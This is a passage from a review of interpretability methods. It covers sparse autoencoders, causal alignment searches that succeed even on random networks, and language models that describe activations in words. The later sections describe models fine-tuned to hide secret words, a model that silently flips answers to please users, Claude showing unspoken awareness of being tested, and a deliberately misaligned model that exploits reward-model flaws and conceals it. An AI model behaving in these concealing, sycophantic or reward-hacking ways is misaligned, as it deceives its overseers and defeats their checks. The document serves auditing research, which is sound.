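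Noël then switched off individual latents and measured the change in the model's next-token predictions, relative to the size of the intervention. Latents from the free decoder had 1.11 times the effect of those from a decoder limited to 0.80, with a confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.27. With a stricter limit of 0.90, the ratio was 1.36, with an interval of 1.24 to 1.58. A higher ratio is expected under the stricter limit if soft-frozen decoders learn, because they have less room to do so. Compared with a completely untrained autoencoder, the ratio was 2.10. Noël attributes most of that advantage to the encoder, but the comparison can't cleanly separate the encoder's contribution from the decoder's, because a soft-frozen decoder has also learned something.

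The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a causal test that does distinguish trained decoders from frozen ones. In this test, by Makelov and colleagues, researchers use a few latents to control which person a language model names as the recipient of an action. Autoencoders with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained ones. Unlike general causal editing scores, this test uses a task whose internal computation researchers had already studied in detail.

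The choice of metric also matters in *SAE-Audit* (2026), which applies an autoencoder to clinical trials. For each attribute of a trial, the paper picks the best single feature on half of the trials and scores it on the other half. Trained features reached an average F1 of 0.40, random directions 0.22 and single entries in the activation 0.14. But when probes used the features to predict whether a trial would be completed, the trained autoencoder was only 1.8 percentage points more accurate than a random dictionary, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

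The size of trained autoencoders' advantage in reconstruction depends on the data. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the frozen-decoder baseline to numerical summaries of satellite images. With 16 active latents, the baseline explained 78% of the variance in one set of summaries, compared with 70% for the first 16 principal components. In a second set, it explained 53%, compared with 91.6% for trained autoencoders.

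Another way to check the learned directions is to compare autoencoders trained from different random seeds, as Gerasimov and colleagues did for GPT-2. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, also from ICML 2026, reports that reconstruction can appear to have converged while directions from different seeds are hardly more similar than those of random dictionaries. Longer training made the directions more similar across seeds. A short training run could therefore make a trained decoder look no better than a frozen one.

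In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) studied latents from autoencoders trained on two image models. Li matched each latent to the latent with the most similar direction in an autoencoder from another seed, removed each from the image model's activations, and compared the resulting changes in the output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Across three settings, 12 to 70% of pairs passed. When the second autoencoder had a frozen random decoder, none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed.

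That zero is less informative than it looks. In the layer where Li removes the latents, the squared relative difference between two removals is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ the similarity of their activity and r their relative strength. At the best possible strength, this equals 1 − (cρ)², so it can't fall to 0.25 unless c is at least 0.87. A random direction in a space this large has practically no chance of being that close to a learned one.

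In the other, more useful control, Li let the autoencoders' directions train freely, but on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations. Only 1 of 5,120 pairs passed, so the agreement between normally trained autoencoders comes from structure in the activations beyond their covariance. However, Li didn't randomize the image models, so some of that structure could come from the images.

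## Causal alignments found in random networks

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so researchers also change the activations and see how the output changes, as Li, Hopkins and colleagues did with the Othello network. This seems safer than decoding because the right answer has to come from the network, not from the probe alone.

However, an intervention requires choosing which part of the activations to change. In much recent work, a training procedure makes this choice, so the intervention has a trained part, just as a probe does. If that part is flexible enough, it can make a random network appear to follow an algorithm that it doesn't implement.

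### Matching a network to an algorithm

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. An obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, and then compares them. A network that always answers correctly may or may not work this way.

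An interchange intervention tests this with two inputs, called the base and the source. Suppose the base is (A, A, B, C) and the source is (D, E, F, F). We run the algorithm on the base, but replace the variable for the left pair with its value from the source, which is "unequal". Both pairs now count as unequal, so the output changes from false to true. We then do the same in the network by taking the part of the activation that supposedly holds this variable in the source run and copying it into the base run. If the network's output is also true, the intervention is a match.

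Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions on which the network and the algorithm agree. If they agree on every intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. On a true-or-false task with balanced answers, guessing gives an IIA of about 0.5.

The difficulty is to find the right part of the activation. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that checks whether two inputs are both 1. It has two hidden units:

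h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. Suppose we guess that h₁ holds the first input. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, we copy h₁ = 0.60 from the source run into the base run, where h₂ = 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The algorithm outputs "true", because its first input is now 1 and its second was already 1.

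But the hidden units are only the two inputs rotated by 20°. If we undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate and reapply the rotation, the network outputs "true" as predicted. The network does keep the two inputs separate, each along a direction that combines both hidden units.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation from examples. It leaves the network's weights fixed, rotates the activation, copies some coordinates from the source, rotates back and lets the network finish its computation. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. The resulting match between the algorithm's variables and directions in the activations is called an alignment.

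Geiger and colleagues tested three algorithms that all solve the two-pair task. The table shows the IIA for a network with 16 units per layer and eight dimensions per variable.

| Intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of both pairs | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Equality of the left pair only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

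The method clearly separates the first algorithm from the third, and it places the two equalities in the first layer. Without a rotation, the best match found by searching groups of units had an IIA of only 0.60 in that layer. The scores with a rotation are for the same interventions that trained it, so they don't show how well it works on new ones.

Even with a perfect IIA, a researcher can be wrong about what the aligned directions represent. Geiger and colleagues also studied a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. They found a perfect alignment for a variable that records whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a second rotation split the aligned directions into parts that held the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98, so the directions stored the two words rather than the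 relation between them. The same check on the pairs of objects gave an IIA of about 0.5, so in that case the network had represented equality itself.

Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on random networks that performed at chance. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input, because a larger random network offers more directions to search. They regard the experiment as evidence that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. That is a fair reading of the small-network results, but the wide networks show that even a rotation can find a partial alignment in a network that has learned nothing.

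### A map that can align anything

A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow any map φ that is one-to-one, so that it has an inverse. The intervention applies φ to the activation, copies some of the resulting coordinates from the source and applies φ⁻¹. They prove that, for interventions with values that come from real inputs, a φ exists that perfectly aligns any algorithm with any network under five assumptions:

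1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs have different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that makes the network produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

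The second assumption is plausible for transformers because Nikolaou and colleagues show that different prompts almost surely have different activations. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for every layer of a randomly initialized transformer. The third assumption can fail in a language model with a very large vocabulary, though Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

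The proof constructs φ in two steps. First, φ turns each activation into a list of numbers, each of which is enough to identify the whole activation, and so the input. This is possible because there are only countably many activations and uncountably many real numbers to label them with.

The intervention copies one number from the source's list into the base's list. In the new list, that number identifies the source and all the others identify the base. No ordinary input produces such a list unless the intervention changes nothing, so in the second step we can freely choose which activation φ⁻¹ returns for it. The two inputs determine what the algorithm would output after the intervention, so we can define φ⁻¹ to return an activation that makes the network produce that output. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists.

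In this construction, the map runs the algorithm. The network only has to preserve its input up to the layer being analyzed and be able to produce each output afterwards, and a random network can do both. The same problem arises when a large probe learns a task from its labels, except that here the map learns which activations to feed back into the network.

### Experiments on random networks

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. The identity map uses the network's units as they are, the linear map works like the rotation in DAS, and the non-linear map is a neural network designed to be easy to invert.

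On the task with the two pairs, the linear map largely reproduced the original study's pattern, with IIA falling sharply by the third layer. The non-linear map reached near-perfect IIA in all three layers, which removed the evidence that the equalities belong to a particular layer. On a network with random weights, the most flexible map still reached an IIA above 0.8.

The second task was to complete a sentence with the right name. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the right completion is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, intervening on half the dimensions of a middle layer.

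Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned this task, but the non-linear map had a perfect IIA on the randomly initialized version of every model. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the largest non-linear map had a nearly perfect IIA at every step tested, including the first. The linear map's IIA rose roughly along with the model's accuracy.

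These random models violate the fifth assumption, since they don't solve the task. They can still reach a high IIA, because IIA counts only runs with an intervention, and in those runs φ⁻¹ can determine the output. Without an intervention, φ⁻¹ undoes φ and the model gives its usual wrong answers. Anyone who reports an IIA should therefore also report the model's accuracy on the same task without interventions.

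The non-linear map also failed in one case where the theorem suggests it could succeed. For the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, the map's IIA stayed near 0.5 even on the trained network. Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same activation among 1.28 million, so the information was available. When they trained the map on only 1,000 interventions, it reached 0.99 on those interventions, but with 1.28 million it never exceeded 0.55. The map was probably too small to represent the complicated function that the proof describes. The map's capacity can therefore explain a low IIA as well as a high one.

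### Many explanations for one small network

A more rigid map doesn't guarantee a single answer either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough for a computer to check huge numbers of possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true.

They started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of units that matched the algorithms' intermediate variables with an IIA of 1. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm. They also worked in the opposite direction, first looking for circuits, which are parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed. They found 85 and then assigned logic gates such as AND and OR to the units in each. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent assignments each, for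 a total of 45,543.

In a circuit from another of their XOR networks, one first-layer unit can be read as either of two logic gates, depending on where the threshold between "false" and "true" is set. The unit counts as NAND (true unless both inputs are true) with the threshold at −0.003, and as NOR (true only if both inputs are false) with the threshold at 0.321. Both readings are possible because the unit's activation is lowest when both inputs are true, higher when one is, and highest when neither is, so a threshold can go in either gap. The later units have readings that fit both choices.

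The totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. In the same network, four algorithms had matches with an IIA of 1. One computes "A or B" and "not both", and another computes "neither" and "both". Their matches use the same pairs of units with true and false reversed, so most people would call them one explanation. Some other matches differ only because two units compute the same gate. But the two readings of the first-layer unit really do conflict about what it computes.

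Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches with an IIA of 1 rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such match. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers for up to four gates. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

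Méloux and colleagues mention only briefly that some randomly initialized networks happen to compute a logic gate without training, and that these networks also had multiple explanations. This differs from the result on Pythia because these random networks do solve the task. An explanation of one may correctly describe how it works, but it can't be evidence of learning.

Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on what it is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if the goal is to predict or control the network. If the goal is to say which algorithm the network learned, a perfect IIA for one candidate isn't enough, because others may score just as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by some of the same authors, treats this as a general problem of statistical inference.

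### Interventions that create their own effect

Even an intervention along a single direction can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when researchers copy only part of an activation, which is called subspace patching. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B changes B's activation to

b + (v·a − v·b)v,

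where a and b are the original activations.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between the two prompts, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second would change the output, but it is zero for both prompts. Let the two activations be a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0), and choose the diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71). The difference v·a − v·b is 1.41, so patching along v adds (1, 1) to b and gives (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is now 1.

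Only one coordinate distinguishes the prompts, and only the other affects the output. The patch along v creates a connection between them that the network doesn't normally use, which makes v seem to carry the distinguishing feature. Copying the whole activation from A would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged, so comparing the two patches can reveal the error.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find such a direction in a language model completing sentences like the one about the mango. The direction was in a layer that, according to earlier work, contributes almost nothing to the task. They argue that such directions are probably common in the layers between two parts of a model that pass a feature along. But they don't reject subspace patching in general. On the same task, they also used DAS to find a direction that further experiments confirmed was part of the model's normal computation.

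In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions, though they credit the criticism with advancing the field. Both groups include people who developed or used these methods.

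Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is partly about what an explanation is for. Wu and colleagues also defend DAS by arguing that its explanations predict and control what the model does. That is a good defence if the goal is to steer the model, but it is weaker for claims about how the model works when nobody intervenes, because the patched activation in the example never occurs naturally.

### Testing the map on new inputs and random networks

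The sentence task gives the best evidence that testing on new inputs can show when the map, rather than the model, is performing the task. In the main experiment by Sutter and colleagues, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When the researchers used test names that were all different from the training names, they could no longer find an alignment for the random 410-million-parameter model, even with a complex map. On the trained model, the non-linear map still had perfect IIA, and the linear map had reasonably high IIA.

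A likely explanation is that a random model has no general mechanism for choosing between two names. The map has to learn which activations make the model output each particular name, and this doesn't help with names the map wasn't trained on. In the trained model, the map only has to change a signal about who is giving, and the model itself then produces the right name.

But testing on new inputs isn't always enough. The objects in the equality task are random vectors, so practically every test input is new, yet the non-linear map still scored above 0.8 on a random network. In this task, the map could learn a general rule for comparing vectors and needed only two outputs. A useful test needs inputs on which the network's solution should still work but the map's own solution should fail.

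A more general control is to compare the trained model's IIA with that of a random network. Researchers have to refit the map on the random network, as they would with a probe. For the non-linear map on the main sentence task, the random model's IIA was perfect, so a perfect IIA on the trained model isn't evidence that it learned the algorithm. The trained model may still have learned it, because the map could compute the answer itself in the random model and use a learned variable in the trained one.

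The comparison also requires training the map for long enough. On Pythia, the IIA often stayed low for a long time and then jumped, so a researcher who stopped too early would conclude that the random network couldn't be aligned. Sutter and colleagues also failed to find a good alignment for one of five retrained Pythia models that had learned the task, and they suspect the map's training was the cause.

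### What could justify a linear map

The simplest response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, which its proof doesn't cover. Sutter and colleagues tested this restriction on networks with a known algorithm. They used a task with two equivalent solutions, "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)", and trained one network to follow each.

From the second layer on, linear maps had a perfect IIA for the algorithm that each network had learned. For the other algorithm, their IIA was about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. Non-linear maps had an almost perfect IIA for both algorithms in both networks. So linear maps can identify the right algorithm where non-linear maps can't. But Sutter and colleagues had trained each network to store the variables in separate groups of units, which guaranteed that a linear map would fit. The experiment doesn't show that networks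 store variables this way without being trained to.

Linear maps can also be flexible in a large network. Choosing a 256-dimensional subspace of BERT's 768 dimensions, as Geiger and colleagues did, involves 256 × 512 = 131,072 free parameters. In Pythia, the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that the linear map may also have learned some of the task. The diagonal direction in Makelov and colleagues' example is linear too.

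One argument for linearity is that a layer starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can read a linearly stored variable directly. But layers also apply non-linear functions, and several layers together can decode a variable that no weighted sum could recover. The Othello network shows that researchers can decide too early, since its record of the discs looked non-linear until they probed for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

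The evidence on whether networks represent concepts linearly is mixed. Sutter and colleagues cite studies in which recurrent networks store sequences non-linearly, and others in which language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A linear map can still capture a circle, because the circle lies in a plane that a rotation can isolate. But a circle rules out the simplest version of the linear hypothesis, in which each concept has a single direction.

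Since the linear map's IIA followed Pythia's performance during training, Sutter and colleagues are inclined to think that the variable in the sentence task is represented linearly, though they admit they can't justify this formally. A good score with a linear map can't settle the question, because using one already assumes the linear representation it is supposed to reveal. They recommend linear maps where there are other reasons to expect a linear representation. Otherwise, they say, researchers may have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, a trade-off that the debate about probes never resolved.

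## Language models that describe activations in words

A flexible map can make a random network appear to follow an algorithm because training lets the map compute part of the algorithm itself. A verbalizer, which describes activations in words, has a much larger trained part because it is a whole language model. It writes ordinary English, so nobody has to label latents or choose a property in advance, but it may give a sensible answer that doesn't depend on the activations at all.

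### How activations become text

Patchscopes needs no training if the target model also serves as the verbalizer. The target model first processes a text, such as a sentence about the United States. A researcher then copies one token's activation into a second run, in which the model completes a prompt like "The name of the currency is". The model continues the prompt as if it had computed the activation in that run.

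Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) copies every token's activations at one layer and fine-tunes the verbalizer to answer questions about them. The training examples come from conversations in which the target model had an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, so researchers know the right answers.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, apply the same idea with more varied training. Their million or so examples include yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive. Another task needs no labels: the oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones whose activations it receives. The oracle's prompt has a placeholder for each activation v. At that position, the oracle's own activation h becomes

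h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

so v contributes only its direction.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method that Anthropic published in May 2026, describes activations rather than answering questions about them. One language model turns an activation into a short description, and another turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards descriptions from which the second model can rebuild the original activation.

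Suppose a verbalizer mentions dollars when given an activation from the sentence about the United States. The target model may have retrieved the currency while processing the sentence, or the activation may only identify the country and the verbalizer may have supplied the currency from its own training. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested which of these happens. They call information privileged if a person can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

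### Questions that need only the text

Li and colleagues began with a benchmark from earlier work on Patchscopes and LIT. Its questions cover facts in six categories, such as a country's currency or the company behind a product. They used Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbalizer, and compared Patchscopes and LIT with an input-only baseline, in which the same model got the original text and the question but no activations. A response counted as correct if the answer appeared in its first 20 tokens.

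They also trained a separate model to recover the input text from the activations at layer 15. Llama then answered the questions from this recovered text alone. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Category | Original text only | LIT | Patchscopes | Recovered text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Dish's country | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
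| Athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

On average, LIT only matched the text-only baseline, and Patchscopes did much worse, even though it produced one answer for each layer of the verbalizer and needed only one to be correct. With another model, Ministral 8B, the text-only baseline scored 0.68, compared with 0.61 for LIT and 0.27 for Patchscopes.

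The recovered text worked as well as the original. This is consistent with the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost surely have different activations. A verbalizer could therefore do well by recovering the text and answering from it, much as guided backpropagation produces a convincing map by partly reconstructing the image.

These results show that the benchmark can't detect privileged information, because the text and general knowledge are enough to get the same score. They don't show that LIT works by recovering the text. LIT was significantly better than the text-only baseline on both questions about athletes. This may be because LIT learned in training to answer briefly, while the baseline may run out of tokens before answering. But a version of Llama given the same question-and-answer training, with text in place of activations, scored lower than LIT on both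 questions when given the recovered text (0.52 and 0.39). LIT may therefore have extracted something useful from the athletes' activations.

### Facts about invented people

Li and colleagues tested whether a verbalizer reports the target model's knowledge or its own by training the target model on facts that the verbalizer had not been trained on. Their dataset, PersonaQA, contains biographies of and interviews with fictional people. Each person has a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game.

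In the original version, these attributes fit the person's name, so a model can guess some of them. The shuffled version assigns the attributes at random. The fantasy version uses made-up people with made-up attributes. Li and colleagues confirmed that the target model had learned the fantasy facts and that a model without this training could not predict them.

They later made a larger fantasy set, with 200 people and at most ten options for each attribute, and trained the verbalizer on it as well. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six attributes.

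| Version | Model that learned the facts | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Target | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | Target | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | Target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger fantasy | Target and verbalizer | – | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Larger fantasy | Verbalizer | – | 0.37 | 0.27 |

When only the target model had learned the fantasy facts, both methods scored zero on every attribute. On the shuffled version, the verbalizer's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. For example, the verbalizer would be more likely to name the country a person's name suggests than the one in the target's training data.

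The last row reverses the test by using an unmodified Llama as the target. This model had not been trained on the fantasy people, so a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero. Accuracy was slightly higher than when both models were trained on the facts. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses from a list of ten, and Patchscopes is allowed many attempts. But the verbalizer still attributed invented foods and countries to a model that had no record of them.

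### What a score of zero can mean

LIT's low accuracy on the shuffled version (0.04) is more informative than the zeros on the fantasy version. To answer correctly on the fantasy version, the verbalizer would have had to produce invented words it had never seen, which may be impossible even if the activation contains the fact. The shuffled version avoids this problem because its answers are real foods and countries.

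Alternatively, the facts may not have been readable from the activations at all. A model can have learned a person's favourite drink without representing it every time their name appears. Li and colleagues checked this on the larger fantasy set with a linear probe, which averaged 0.25, about the same as LIT and below Patchscopes. Guessing evenly among ten options would score 0.10, so the probe recovered little of the information.

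The probe learned from only 160 people, or about 16 for each of the ten options, which is very few for a classifier that gets thousands of numbers per activation. Its result therefore doesn't show whether the facts were absent from the activations or present in a form that the probe couldn't learn from so few examples.

The choice of layer also affects the results. Li and colleagues averaged their main results over the first 15 of Llama's 32 layers. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) found that an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B recovered a hidden word 6% of the time from activations halfway through the model and 41% of the time from activations three quarters of the way through.

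So a score of zero can mean that the verbalizer didn't use the relevant information in the activations or that the information wasn't there. The reversed test avoids this ambiguity because the target certainly lacked the facts, so it is the best evidence that verbalizers report their own knowledge.

### Secrets that only the target model has learned

*Activation Oracles* reports that oracles can recover knowledge that a model gained from fine-tuning, even when the input doesn't contain it. In the main test, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 copies of the language model Gemma-2-9B. Other researchers had fine-tuned each copy to give hints about one secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the ordinary model. It named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

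The oracle could not have reached 21% accuracy using only the prompt and its own knowledge. The prompts and the oracle were the same for all 20 copies, so it would have given the same answer for every copy. That answer could be right for at most one copy in 20, which limits accuracy to 5%. The oracle must have used something that differed between the copies, and only their weights differed. This kind of dependence on the model was missing in PersonaQA. Torrielli and colleagues repeated the test with four oracles and found accuracies of 17% to 65%, also well above 5%.

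In the same paper, the oracle found a hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. This result is less relevant here because the instruction was in the prompt, in a simple encoding called base64, so a verbalizer that recovered the prompt might have been able to decode it.

The secret word is also easier to recover than the facts in PersonaQA. Each copy has one secret, which affects much of what it writes, while a PersonaQA model has learned many separate facts that it uses only occasionally. Torrielli and colleagues note that oracles give few correct answers on PersonaQA.

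Results on more realistic tasks have been worse. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) found that publicly released oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and made up details when pressed. Many apparent successes came from what the paper calls text inversion, in which an oracle paraphrases the text around an activation. This is unsurprising, since much of an oracle's training consists of predicting nearby tokens.

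*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an online account of the study, describes a useful control that is easy to run. In experiments on Chinese models, the researchers gave the oracle no activations at all, and its answers were at least as good as with them. Another experiment tested whether the oracle could detect cases where the target model changed its answer to agree with a user without mentioning this in its reasoning. The oracle scored 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5. A probe scored 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training data.

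Torrielli and colleagues asked four oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 and found that the ratings didn't help to tell right answers from wrong ones. The share of 20 repeated answers that agreed was a much better guide. For one model that was hiding the word "blue", the oracle rated both a right and a wrong answer at 100%, while the agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

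### Oracles that miss the secret they trained on

Someone who suspects a model is hiding something might train an oracle on that model. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that this can backfire. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained oracles on activations from each copy.

For the copies that gave hints and had trained only on the secret-word game, the results were as follows.

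| Oracle's training activations came from | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

An oracle trained on a copy hiding "leaf" was therefore especially bad at reporting "leaf". When a copy hid both "leaf" and "moon", it reported "moon" much more readily than "leaf". For copies that had learned to refuse all requests for the secret, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

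A probe on the oracle's own activations could identify the secret word well above chance, even when the oracle didn't name it. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the changes that oracle training had made to layers 18 to 23, the probability of the right word rose. A likely explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the secret word because it was present in almost every training example but was almost never the right answer.

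The study covers only one model and five words, but it shows that an oracle's failure to reveal a secret isn't evidence that the model has none. Verbalizers can omit information that is in the activations, as well as add information that isn't there.

### Training natural language autoencoders

An NLA has a verbalizer, AV, and a reconstructor, AR. If h is an activation and z is the description that the verbalizer writes for it, training reduces the average reconstruction error

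L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖².

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) measures success by explained variance, 1 − L/E‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the average activation.

This objective does not require a description to be true or even readable. When the researchers started from plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. So they first asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to summarize texts by describing what a language model reading them must be "thinking about", and trained both parts on these summaries. This brought the explained variance to 0.3 or 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty kept the verbalizer close to its earlier writing style.

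The reconstructor evidently uses the ordinary meaning of the descriptions rather than a private code shared by the two parts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse.

### The developers' evidence

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in settings where they knew what an activation should contain. Scores improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification task. They acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably score highly on all these tasks, so the tasks don't test for privileged information.

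Experiments that changed the activations are more convincing. In one, Claude was completing a couplet, and the NLA's description of an activation suggested that the next line would end in "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, changed related words too, and used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations. Adding the difference between these two activations to Claude's own activation changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

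In another experiment, Claude was asked for an odd number but told that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description of its activation and steering with the difference produced more odd numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence that the description captures the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out a weaker reading, in which the added vector works much like a new instruction in the prompt. On that reading, the experiment shows that the activation affects the choice, but not that it represents a belief.

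The NLA also helped the developers find a real fault. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions mentioned the other language long before Claude wrote any of it, so the researchers looked for, and found, training examples in which the prompt had been translated but the answer had not. The training data confirmed a specific prediction based on the descriptions, although a false description could in principle also lead to a true discovery.

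They also used NLAs to look for signs that Claude represented a situation as a test without saying so. They checked 50 tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts met this criterion, and on seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned a test in its output. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4%.

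Šekrst and Geld object that the NLA may be responding to artificial prompts or the typical format of a benchmark, either of which would also differ between tests and ordinary use. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the measured awareness, but this also changed the text, so it can't rule out their explanation. In a third comparison, the researchers kept the prompts the same. Adding a vector associated with being tested raised the measured awareness, and subtracting the vector lowered it. This is better evidence that the NLA responds to the activations and not only to the prompt, although it doesn't show that the vector stands for a belief.

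The audit of a deliberately misaligned model has a different problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from fictional documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. It then learned to exploit those flaws and to hide this. AI agents with an NLA found the cause even without access to the training data, and some of the NLA's descriptions named the fictional study.

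But the NLA began as a copy of the misaligned model, so the verbalizer had also learned about the fictional study. The information may have come from the verbalizer's weights rather than the activation, as in the reversed PersonaQA test. The result is still useful to an auditor because the target model did contain the information, but it doesn't show that the model was using that information at that moment. Running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help separate the two explanations.

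### False claims in the descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. In the NLA for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about general themes were right, compared with 28% about named people or things and 24% about other details. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training.

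Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting a description's themes more than its details, and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. True claims do recur more often than false ones. Removing a true claim from a description also harms the reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one, but the difference is too noisy to use for checking individual claims. These tests cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. People need an NLA for claims about the model's plans or beliefs, and nobody knows how often those claims are false.

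A false description can support a good reconstruction. Researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from ordinary summaries and the other from deliberately false ones. The explained variance was 0.70 for the first and 0.68 for the second. The first NLA's claims were right 7.6% of the time, down from 21% before reinforcement learning, and the second's were right 0.7% of the time.

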